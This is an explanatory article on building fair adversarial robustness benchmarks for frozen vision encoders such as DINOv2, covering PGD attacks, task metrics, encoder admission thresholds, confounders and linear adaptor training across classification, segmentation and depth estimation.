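# Designing fair adversarial robustness benchmarks for vision encoders that serve many tasks

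## Background: encoders, adaptors and adversarial images

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a representation, a set of numbers that other, much smaller networks can use to carry out a task. Engineers train a general-purpose encoder once, on a large collection of images, and reuse it to classify photographs, outline objects, estimate the distance to each surface, find matching pictures or write captions. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong output. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to give correct output on such images, and researchers measure it with benchmarks that attack many networks under the same rules.

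Several of the encoders that recur in this literature come from Meta. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder on 142 million images by self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels, aiming for features that would work on new tasks without further training of the encoder. Developers can therefore keep the encoder frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, and train only an adaptor (also called a head), often a single layer, for each new task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 7 billion parameters and reported state-of-the-art object detection and segmentation with the encoder still frozen. They also note that several adaptors can share one pass through the encoder, which saves computation.

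Sharing encoders creates a security risk. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, observe that practitioners now routinely build on publicly available encoders, so that many applications share the same core network. An attacker can often download the exact weights an application runs on.

### From an image to tokens

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. The encoder cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and P = 16, there are 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.

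A linear layer, which computes weighted sums of its inputs, maps the values of each patch to a vector of fixed length D. D is also 768 in the Base network and is 1,024 in the Large one. The encoder puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors. It then adds a position code to every vector, because the vectors would not otherwise show where each patch came from. The 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information among all the vectors, and then a small network processes each vector separately.

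The output is again 197 vectors of 768 numbers. The class token now represents the whole image. Each patch token represents one patch, though self-attention has mixed in information from the rest of the image.

DINOv2 works the same way with patches of 14 pixels, so the same photograph gives 256 patch tokens. Its training used one objective for the class token and another for the patch tokens. In both, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the student's own past versions. The class-token objective gives the two networks different crops of one image. The patch-token objective hides some patches from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for them. This second objective matters for dense tasks, which need an output for every pixel.

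### From tokens to a prediction

For classification, the adaptor is usually one linear layer that computes a score for each possible label from the class token. The label with the highest score is the prediction. With ten labels and D = 768, this layer has 7,680 weights and ten constants, compared with 86 million parameters in a Base encoder.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. In the simplest set-up that Oquab and colleagues used, a linear layer computes class scores from each patch token separately. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 512 × 512 pixels yields a 32 × 32 map of scores. The adaptor enlarges this map to 512 × 512 by interpolation, then picks the highest-scoring class at each pixel. Oquab and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure cannot easily produce fine detail, but the adaptor is so simple that the result depends mostly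 on the encoder.

Depth estimation predicts how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera. Oquab and colleagues join the class token to every patch token, which gives vectors of 1,536 numbers for a Base encoder. They also enlarge the grid of vectors by a factor of four. A linear layer then scores 256 equal depth intervals, and the adaptor computes a distance from these scores.

An adaptor can also be a whole language model, far larger than the encoder's other adaptors. In PaliGemma, for example, a language model produces text from the output of a frozen encoder called SigLIP. *Dithering Defense* (2026) includes PaliGemma in an evaluation that also covers retrieval, captioning and question answering.

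The three simple adaptors use different encoder outputs: the class token, the patch tokens, or both. In principle, an attacker could alter an image so that its class token changes a lot while its patch tokens barely change. Classification would then fail, but the segmentation adaptor would be almost unaffected.

### Accuracy, mIoU and RMSE

Each task has its own usual metric. For classification, it is accuracy, the fraction of images that the model labels correctly. A model that labels 47 of 50 images correctly has an accuracy of 0.94.

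The usual metric for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, the intersection is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotation assign to the class, and the union is the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Suppose an image has 16 pixels, 12 of road and 4 of car. The model labels 10 of the road pixels correctly and the other two as car. It labels 3 of the car pixels correctly and the other one as road.

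- Road: intersection 10, union 10 + 2 + 1 = 13, so IoU = 10/13 ≈ 0.77.
- Car: intersection 3, union 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so IoU = 3/6 = 0.50.

The mean of the two is 0.63. The fraction of correct pixels is 13/16, or 0.81. The mIoU is lower because the small class counts as much as the large one. On a real dataset, evaluators normally add the pixel counts over all images before dividing.

Root mean square error (RMSE), for depth, is

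RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (predicted depth − true depth)² ),

where the sum runs over n pixels. If a model is wrong by 0.1 metres at three pixels and by 1 metre at a fourth, the mean of the squares is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 1)/4 = 0.2575, and the RMSE is about 0.51 metres. The average error is only 0.325 metres, so a few large mistakes can dominate the metric.

Lower RMSE is better, unlike accuracy and mIoU, so a successful attack on depth estimation raises the score. Oquab and colleagues report that, from the smallest DINOv2 encoder to the largest, mIoU for segmentation on the ADE20k dataset rises from 44.3 to 49.0 per cent, while RMSE on the indoor scenes of NYU-Depth falls from 0.449 to 0.344. Accuracy and mIoU always lie between 0 and 1, but RMSE has no fixed upper limit, so no natural value marks the adaptor's complete failure.

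### Adversarial images and projected gradient descent

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the standard definition for classification. Let x be an image with correct label y, and let δ be a change to its pixel values. The changed image x + δ is adversarial if the classifier's highest score goes to some label other than y and if δ belongs to a set of allowed changes. The most common choice of set is

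‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The ℓ∞ norm on the left is the largest change to any single value in the image. The limit ε is normally written as a fraction over 255, because digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image at once. Segmentation and depth estimation have no single label to overturn, so evaluators record how far the mIoU falls or the RMSE rises.

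Ordinary image damage, such as blur or compression, differs from an adversarial attack in that nobody is searching for the worst case. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures accuracy and depth error under such damage. Pulfer and colleagues reserve "robustness" for ordinary damage and call resistance to attackers "security", where most of the literature says "adversarial robustness".

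How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute how changing any pixel would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Benchmarks mostly assume white-box access because a defence that relies on keeping the weights secret may fail once they are public, as many encoders' weights already are.

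The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common reference. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it:

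xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection the method is named after. The attack works as follows.

1. Start from the original image and add to each colour value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the image through the encoder and the adaptor, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for every colour value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
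4. Keep only the sign of each entry. Move the value up by α where the sign is positive and down by α where it is negative.
5. Project: wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value that was originally 120 can move between 112 and 128, in steps of 2. The random start might put it at 123. If the gradient is positive each time, the value rises to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection returns to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used twenty steps in their hardest test on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), which is more than enough to cross the whole permitted range. The formula isn't specific to classification, so an attacker who replaces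 the loss can use the same procedure against another task, or against the encoder's representation without an adaptor.

PGD is also the core of the best-known defence, adversarial training. Engineers attack the network while they train it and use the attacked images, with their correct labels, as training data. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker picks the change to the image that maximises the loss and training finds the weights that minimise this maximum.

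Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. It got 56.1% right under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and ε were the same throughout, so accuracy fell between attacks only because the attacker searched better. An adversarial version of an image may exist even when PGD fails to find one, and Croce and colleagues point out that an exact answer is generally computationally infeasible. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a careless attack makes a model look safer than it is. For RMSE, the error that the attack found is a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

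### Robustness beyond classification

For years researchers tested these attacks almost entirely on image classifiers. Arnab, Miksik and Torr criticized this in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and their tests of eight segmentation architectures showed that findings about classifiers may not hold for other tasks. Mądry and colleagues had found that, among classifiers trained on unmodified images, the smallest were the most vulnerable. Arnab and colleagues found no such pattern in segmentation, where attacks affected a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one. The RobustBench leaderboard, with more than 120 evaluations, nevertheless began with classification alone, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) still describes reliability research as mainly about classifiers. That benchmark tests 76 segmentation models and 61 object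 detectors under attack, but each model was built for only one of the two tasks, so the results don't show how a single encoder fares across tasks.

A good classification score under attack shows only that the attacker did not push the class token across a boundary between labels. It gives no direct information about the patch tokens. Testing classification alone might be enough if the score also showed that the encoder's representation hardly changed under any permitted attack. Such an encoder would protect every simple adaptor attached to it, because all adaptors receive their input from the same encoder and the output of a linear adaptor cannot change much if its input hardly changes.

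The available results suggest that an encoder's robustness on one task cannot be inferred from its robustness on another. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) includes a network trained with labels and then frozen. Under attack, its score on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, fell 55%, from 76.1 to 34.5, while its segmentation score on PASCAL VOC fell 78%, from 74.2 to 16.5. The two scores have different scales, so this does not establish that segmentation is the more fragile task.

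In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, a 2024 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues asked whether an encoder's robustness on one task carries over to others. They froze a Base-size encoder from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and the Small and Base encoders from DINOv2, then trained linear adaptors on them for classification (three datasets), segmentation (three datasets) and depth estimation (NYU-Depth). They used two kinds of attack. The representation attack uses only the encoder and runs PGD to push the class token or the patch tokens as far as possible from their original values. The task attacks run PGD through the adaptor, with a loss suited to the task. For the representation attack and the attack on classification, they allowed ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255 from a random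 start. They repeated all the attacks on a second copy of the DINO encoder, which they had fine-tuned with a defence called DeACL.

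## Deciding which encoders can be compared

Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked only DINO and DINOv2 because the other encoders they tried performed too poorly on unmodified images. Any benchmark that covers several tasks likewise needs to attack only encoders that reach a useful clean score on every task. An encoder with a poor clean score has little performance to lose, so a small drop under attack can be mistaken for robustness.

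Pulfer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training linear adaptors on four Base-size encoders and running a representation attack on each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. MAE (masked autoencoder) was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. MSN (masked Siamese network) was trained to match the representation of a partly hidden image to that of another view of the same image.

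| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 90.3 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| DINO | 85.0 | 5.4 | 79.6 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 65.3 |

MAE has the smallest drop by more than ten points, but MSN labels more of the attacked images correctly. MAE's drop is small mainly because it had less accuracy to lose. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) has the same problem in its comparison of two attacked models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision started from a lower clean accuracy than LLaVA and lost less under attack. Fox and colleagues suggest that architecture and training may explain the smaller loss, but the lower starting point could account for some of it.

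A clean score should be compared with what an adaptor could achieve without looking at the image. On ten equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10, and on balanced yes/no questions it gives 0.50. For depth, an adaptor could predict the average depth at every pixel, and its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the true depths. An encoder whose clean score barely beats this baseline shouldn't be in the benchmark, because we could learn almost nothing about the encoder from its attacked score.

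### The disagreement over SimCLR

Kowalczuk and colleagues rejected two encoders, SimCLR and SimSiam. Both methods train a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image, and SimCLR also pushes the representations of different images apart. After preliminary experiments, the researchers judged these representations insufficient for high-quality segmentation or depth estimation. They gave no threshold and published no scores for either encoder in the paper or its appendices, so readers cannot check how far short the encoders fell.

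SimCLR scores much better in other published results. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy report clean segmentation scores for eight frozen encoders on PASCAL VOC in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. All eight are ResNet-50s, which are convolutional and have neither patch tokens nor a class token. SimCLR reaches an mIoU of 75.6, compared with 77.9 for VICReg, the best of the eight, and 74.2 for a network trained with labels. A benchmark that admitted the supervised network based on this dataset would therefore have to admit SimCLR too.

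The adaptor probably explains much of the disagreement. Kowalczuk and colleagues used linear adaptors, whereas Çağatan and colleagues used DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network with many layers of its own that combines information from neighbouring positions and at several scales. Both studies tested DINO on PASCAL VOC, where its Base vision transformer scored 0.56 with a linear adaptor and its ResNet-50 scored 0.77 with DeepLabV3+. SimCLR with DeepLabV3+ scored about 20 points higher than an encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues accepted with a linear adaptor.

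These figures don't isolate the effect of the adaptor, because the two studies also differ in architecture. A standard ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid of positions, whereas a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches keeps a 14 × 14 grid. Kowalczuk and colleagues do not say whether they used the public ResNet-50 version of SimCLR, but if they did, a linear layer would have had a quarter as many positions to work with. Çağatan and colleagues did not test depth estimation, where SimCLR may well have failed.

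SimCLR looks weaker on other tasks. Çağatan and colleagues found that, with frozen encoders, it had the lowest clean score of the eight on CityScapes, a segmentation dataset of street scenes (58.8, against 66.5 for the best), and on COCO object detection (32.2, against 40.5). On PASCAL VOC it came seventh but was only 2.3 points behind the best, so a designer who checked only that dataset would miss the wider gaps on the other two.

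The decision to admit an encoder therefore applies only to a particular adaptor and dataset. A benchmark can report that SimCLR fails with a linear layer on a given dataset, but the DeepLabV3+ results conflict with the stronger claim that SimCLR's representation is unsuitable for segmentation. Using a larger adaptor would allow more encoders to be admitted, but each score would depend less on the encoder.

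### A worked admission decision

Suppose a benchmark covers classification, segmentation and depth estimation with linear adaptors. Its designer requires an accuracy of at least 0.70 on CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes), an mIoU of at least 0.50 on PASCAL VOC, and an RMSE of at most 0.65 on NYU-Depth. The thresholds are illustrative, but the clean scores are those that Kowalczuk and colleagues measured.

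| Encoder | CIFAR100 accuracy | VOC mIoU | NYU-Depth RMSE | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 | Admit |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.46 | Admit |
| DINO Base | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.61 | Admit |
| DINO Base with DeACL | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.68 | Reject (depth) |

In this example, the designer can't yet decide whether SimCLR can be compared. Its published segmentation score used a different adaptor, and neither study reports a depth score for it. The designer would have to train the linear adaptors and measure the missing values.

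The outcome is sensitive to the thresholds. With a minimum mIoU of 0.60, DINO fails and only DINOv2 remains. Small differences in how researchers train and test an adaptor can also affect the outcome. For the DINOv2 Small encoder on PASCAL VOC, Kowalczuk and colleagues report an mIoU of 0.83, Pulfer and colleagues report 0.814, and *Dithering Defense* reports 0.793. An encoder that misses a threshold by 0.02 or 0.03 may have failed only because of these differences, so a designer should repeat the adaptor training before rejecting it.

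### The bias that a threshold creates

The encoder rejected in the table above is the only one with a defence. DeACL raised DINO's clean depth error from 0.61 to 0.68, which is just enough to fail. However, a strict threshold would have removed the encoder with the lowest depth error under the representation attack. The DeACL copy's error was 0.92, compared with 1.28 for the original DINO and 1.29 and 1.54 for the two DINOv2 encoders.

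Defences commonly reduce clean performance, so a benchmark that admits only encoders above a clean-score threshold could often exclude robust ones. Its readers may then conclude that no encoder resists attack, when the resistant ones were never tested. One remedy is to apply the threshold only to the undefended original, admit its defended copies if it passes, and report the clean scores of both.

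A threshold also narrows the set of encoders to which the conclusions apply. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe their work as an evaluation of self-supervised vision encoders, but they attacked only encoders from the DINO family, because their preliminary test removed the only two other families they had considered. Their results show that DINO encoders are vulnerable on several tasks, but not whether encoders from other families are more or less vulnerable.

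Filtering can even hide a relationship that the benchmark is meant to find. Suppose that, across all encoders, those with better clean segmentation tend to be less robust. If the threshold leaves only encoders with clean scores between 0.80 and 0.83, that range may be too narrow to distinguish the relationship from noise.

A designer can limit these effects by fixing the thresholds before running any attack, so that the results cannot influence which encoders are included. Publishing the clean scores of rejected encoders would also help, and would have settled the question about SimCLR. An encoder that fails on depth but does well on classification can still appear in the classification results, as long as it is left out of any average over all tasks. Absolute thresholds are safer than thresholds relative to the best encoder, because a stronger new encoder would raise the relative thresholds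 and exclude older encoders that had not changed.

### Differences that can explain a result

Encoders that pass the test may still differ in ways that make a comparison hard to interpret. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the task attack on depth raised the RMSE of DINOv2 Base from 0.46 to 2.74, but that of DINO Base only from 0.61 to 1.79. The DINOv2 training objective could be responsible for the larger increase, but so could other differences between the two encoders (confounders), namely their training images, their patch size and whether they learned from a larger model.

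Training data is the largest difference. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, about 110 times the 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set, which most other encoders used. Çağatan and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to comparing DINOv2 with other self-supervised encoders. They include DINOv2 for coverage but warn that definitive comparisons are difficult.

Meta trained the largest DINOv2 model directly and produced the smaller ones by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one. Comparing DINOv2 Small with DINOv2 Base is reasonably fair because both were distilled. DINO Base was not distilled from a larger model, so distillation could account for part of any difference between it and DINOv2 Base.

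Distillation also complicates the study of model size. Pulfer and colleagues attacked four sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, where the system must find pictures of the same building. The largest encoder kept a mean average precision (a measure of how high the correct pictures rank) of 7.4 per cent on the easy queries, while the other three kept between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. Size might be the reason, but the largest encoder is also the only one of the four that Meta did not distil.

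Evidence from another task suggests the opposite. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) adds a defence to a system that finds defects in photographs of manufactured objects. It compares DINOv2 encoders of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters under the same attack, 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. The smallest did best, and its lead was larger on attacked images than on clean ones. All three are distilled, so distillation can't explain this ordering. However, one task and one defence are too little to establish a general rule about size. A benchmark should compare encoders of similar size or report results for each size separately.

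Patch size and input resolution together determine how many tokens an encoder produces. At the same resolution, an encoder with 14-pixel patches has a finer grid for segmentation and depth than one with 16-pixel patches. A designer could give both encoders 256 tokens by enlarging the images for the second from 224 × 224 to 256 × 256 pixels. The attacker could then alter 196,608 colour values instead of 150,528, or 31% more, under the same ε. The designer can equalise either pixels or tokens, but not both, and has to state which in the benchmark.

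Resolution deserves a separate check because it can change the clean score considerably. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes tests of a frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder on seven datasets at both 224 × 224 and 512 × 512 pixels. A robustness benchmark could likewise run each encoder at both resolutions. Running each one only at its developers' preferred resolution would mix the effect of the encoder with that of the image size.

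Masked autoencoders such as MAE produce representations with useful information that a linear layer extracts poorly, which is why MAE trails the other encoders by at least 13 points on Imagenette. Developers usually get around this by fine-tuning, which means training some or all of the encoder's own weights for the task. Çağatan and colleagues tested a partially fine-tuned MAE, which reached 83.6% on ImageNet, between DINOv2 Small (81.3%) and DINOv2 Base (84.4%). MAE would pass most admission tests in this form, but it would no longer be a frozen encoder. A benchmark of frozen encoders should either test MAE frozen, with its lower score, or list the fine-tuned version separately.

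### Broad fields and matched pairs

Researchers have dealt with these confounders in two ways. Pulfer and colleagues chose a broad set of 18 public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) from seven training methods, with between 21 million and more than 1.1 billion parameters. They included only vision transformers with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, and they describe all except DINOv2 as trained on ImageNet.

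Testing a broad set of encoders shows how vulnerable the ones developers can download today are. It can reveal that a weakness is widespread and help a developer choose an encoder, but it can't establish why one encoder does better than another, since any two may differ in several ways. Averages over the set also need care, because a simple mean gives more weight to families that released more sizes. DINOv2, for example, contributes four checkpoints and MAE three.

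The alternative is to compare encoders that differ in one factor. The eight networks in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* all have 23.5 million parameters and were all trained on ImageNet, so they differ mainly in training method. Architectures can also be compared within a single training method. The self-supervised methods DINO and MoCoV3 both have public checkpoints as a ResNet-50 and as a vision transformer of similar size. Under attack, DINO lost less of its ImageNet accuracy as a transformer than as a ResNet-50, while MoCoV3 lost more. Testing only one of the methods would have led to a wrong general conclusion about transformers.

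Çağatan and colleagues could also compare a single method at different training lengths. They used four checkpoints of SwAV, saved after 100, 200, 400 and 800 passes through the data, and clean ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.3% over the series. A designer can use a series like this to test whether longer training changes robustness when the data, architecture and method stay the same.

Researchers can use matched pairs of encoders to study what causes differences in robustness, but only if developers have released suitable pairs. Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that successive versions of MoCo also differ slightly in how their developers altered the training images, and that no public checkpoints exist to separate this from the other changes. The problem is worse for DINOv2, because isolating the effect of its 142 million images would require somebody to train the same method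 on ImageNet alone, which would be expensive. Matched encoders also tend to be older and smaller than the ones in current use, so a well-controlled result may concern networks that few developers would now choose.

A benchmark can combine the two designs by including matched groups in a broad set of encoders. The set tested by Pulfer and colleagues already includes one such group. Its members, DINO, iBOT, MAE and MSN, are all Base transformers with 16-pixel patches and, by their account, ImageNet training. Comparing these four with each other reveals more about the effect of the training method than comparing any of them with DINOv2. In the study by Kowalczuk and colleagues, the best-matched pair is the original DINO encoder and its DeACL copy, which share an architecture, patch size and starting weights.

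### Encoders in use in 2026

The encoders in the attack studies are no longer the newest. DINOv3 has become a common choice, and Siméoni and colleagues' clean results with the frozen encoder suggest that it would easily pass an admission test. *DinoDental* (2026) benchmarks DINOv3 as a single encoder for several kinds of dental image, with fixed adaptors for classification and dense tasks. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested frozen encoders with the same adaptor on recognising images from five generators absent from their training data, and DINOv3 averaged 98.8 compared with 94.7 for DINOv2.

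No published study appears to have attacked DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to the SigLIP encoder, on several tasks. The most recent multi-task attack study, *Dithering Defense*, uses the Small DINOv2 encoder for its main results and the original SigLIP inside PaliGemma. It tests DINOv2 on classification, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval, and SigLIP on captioning and question answering. Because the two encoders share no tasks, the results can't show whether one is more robust than the other.

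Results for DINOv2 may not carry over to DINOv3. *DinoDental* explains that patch tokens can lose spatial detail during very long training even while the representation of the whole image remains good. DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which constrains the relationships among patch tokens. Because this change targets patch tokens, it could alter robustness on dense tasks without altering it on classification.

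The DINOv3 family also has the same confounders as DINOv2, on a larger scale. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter model on LVD-1689M, a dataset of about 1.7 billion images, and distilled it into smaller networks, including convolutional ConvNeXt models. Two DINOv3 encoders can therefore differ in architecture as well as size. A new benchmark would do well to test at least one DINOv2 encoder alongside DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, because its results can be compared with most published multi-task results only through DINOv2.

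## Fixing the adaptors and how they are trained

Each encoder needs an adaptor for every task. A task attack uses gradients through both the adaptor and the encoder, so the score under attack depends on both. If one encoder's adaptor is trained for five epochs and another's for fifty, the difference between their scores may have little to do with the encoders.

A designer can't attach one trained adaptor to every encoder, because each encoder represents images differently. The benchmark can fix only the adaptor's architecture, its input tokens and its training procedure.

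### How a linear adaptor passes on a change

Let z be the representation of the original image and z′ that of the attacked image. A linear adaptor multiplies the representation by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, so its output changes by

(Wz′ + b) − (Wz + b) = W(z′ − z).

The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. It follows that

‖W(z′ − z)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖z′ − z‖,

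where the norm of a vector is its ordinary length. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a related bound on the loss of a linear adaptor, which holds for any task and any method of pretraining.

Two adaptors on the same encoder can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose an encoder represents every cat photograph as (1, 0.1) and every dog photograph as (−1, −0.1). An adaptor computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. Adaptor A has weights (1, 0) and adaptor B has weights (0, 10). For both adaptors, the sum is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so their clean accuracy is 100%.

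Suppose an attacker can move the representation by a distance of 0.3 in any direction. Adaptor A has a norm of 1, so the attacker can lower a cat's score by at most 0.3, to 0.7, and the prediction stays correct. Adaptor B has a norm of 10, so the same attacker can lower the cat's score by 3, to −2, and the prediction becomes "dog". Accuracy under attack is 100% with adaptor A and 0% with adaptor B, although the encoder and the attack are the same.

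Robustness depends on the norm relative to the margin, the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest. Multiplying adaptor A's weights by 10 raises its norm to 10, but the cat's score also rises to 10, so a fall of 3 does no harm. The bound is also only an upper limit, because an attacker who controls pixels may be unable to push the representation in the most damaging direction.

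Çağatan and colleagues measured this amplification on real adaptors. They attacked eight frozen ResNet-50s with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack) and divided the average change in the adaptor's output by the average change in the representation. For a linear adaptor this ratio can't exceed ‖W‖. On ImageNet the ratio was 3.0 for the supervised encoder, 12.5 for BYOL and 17.4 for SwAV. The supervised encoder lost 49% of its accuracy, BYOL 47% and SwAV 67%, so a larger ratio didn't always mean a larger loss.

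They also compared how much the output and the representation changed direction. A regression on both ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset, but each regression used only eight encoders. Their interpretation of the ratios is also inconsistent. In the key to their results table, they take a high ratio as a sign that the encoder dominates, but in the text they attribute it to the adaptor. The interpretation in the text fits the definition better, because a high ratio means that the output changed more than the representation did.

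### A published protocol for three tasks

Kowalczuk and colleagues give the most complete protocol for linear adaptors across several tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

| | Classification | Segmentation | Depth estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer reads | Class token | Each patch token | Class token joined to each patch token |
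| Upsampling | None | Scores, after the layer | Tokens, before the layer |
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | Not stated | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| Epochs | 5 | 50 | 20 |

For segmentation datasets with images of different sizes, such as PASCAL VOC, they cut each image into overlapping windows of equal size, score each window and average the scores where windows overlap. During training they flip images at random and, for segmentation, also crop them.

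Several of these settings affect the norm of W. Weight decay limits it, while the learning rate of 0.5, which is 500 times Adam's default, lets the weights grow quickly. An evaluator who changes one of these settings may get an adaptor with a similar clean score but a different attacked score.

The choice of tokens also affects which attacks an adaptor is vulnerable to. For segmentation, Pulfer and colleagues join the class token to every patch token, enlarge the result by bicubic interpolation and then apply a convolution. An attack that changes only the class token directly alters this adaptor's input, but has no effect on the segmentation adaptor in the table, which doesn't use that token. Two benchmarks could therefore both use segmentation adaptors described as simple and still give different results for which attack is dangerous.

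### Identical settings or equal tuning effort

Kowalczuk and colleagues changed the settings only between tasks, not between encoders or datasets. This rule is easy to reproduce, and it stops an evaluator from favouring one encoder by tuning its adaptor for longer. It can still favour an encoder that suits the settings. The segmentation and depth settings came from the developers of DINOv2, who presumably chose them because they worked well for DINOv2. Kowalczuk and colleagues used them for the original DINO encoder too, and nobody has reported how much better it would have done with settings chosen for it.

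Suppose two encoders carry the same information, but one produces numbers ten times larger. The same change to an adaptor weight then changes the adaptor's output ten times as much for that encoder, so a learning rate that works for the other encoder may be far too high.

Identical settings can still result in different amounts of training. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so five epochs in batches of 16 give about 15,600 weight updates. STL10, another of the classification datasets, has 5,000 labelled training images, so the same settings give about 1,600 updates.

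The alternative is to give every encoder the same tuning effort. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a study of ways to adapt vision encoders, does this. For each dataset, it uses the same adaptor architecture and the same grid of candidate settings for every method, and it searches the grid separately for each method. For the linear adaptor, the grid covers learning rate and weight decay.

Equal tuning effort is the fairer rule for comparing encoders, because it gives each encoder a chance to show what a linear layer can extract from it. It needs a few conditions:

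- Every encoder gets the same grid and the same number of trials. If the best setting for any encoder lies at the edge of the grid, the evaluator extends the grid for all of them.
- The evaluator picks the setting with the best clean score on validation images, which are separate from the test images. Picking by attacked score would amount to a mild defence tailored to one attack.
- The evaluator also reports attacked scores for the runners-up. Adaptors A and B above had identical clean scores, so a choice based on clean scores can settle on a fragile adaptor by chance.

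The extra computation is modest for linear adaptors. If training uses no random cropping or flipping, a frozen encoder needs to process each training image only once, and the evaluator can reuse the stored representations for the whole grid.

An evaluator who lacks the resources for the search can at least compare clean scores with those the encoder's developers published. For DINOv2 Small, Kowalczuk and colleagues got slightly worse scores than the developers on both ADE20k (an mIoU of 0.42 against 0.44) and NYU-Depth (an RMSE of 0.49 against 0.45), which suggests that their adaptors trained properly, though not quite as well as the developers' own.

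Using the developers' own adaptors is another way to get close to those scores. *Dithering Defense* uses Meta's released adaptors for DINOv2 where these exist and trains linear ones for the remaining tasks. Anyone can then attack the same network. This approach works well for a study of one encoder, but in a comparison it would favor encoders whose developers put more effort into their adaptors.

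### Linear adaptors and larger decoders

A larger decoder such as DeepLabV3+ lets more encoders reach a useful clean score, as the disagreement over SimCLR showed, but it also adds weaknesses. Each extra layer can amplify a change in the representation, and the bound on the whole decoder's amplification is the product of its layers' bounds. For example, three layers, each with a norm of 2, could multiply a change by up to 8. DeepLabV3+ also uses features from an early stage of the encoder, so an attack can reach its output without passing through the final representation.

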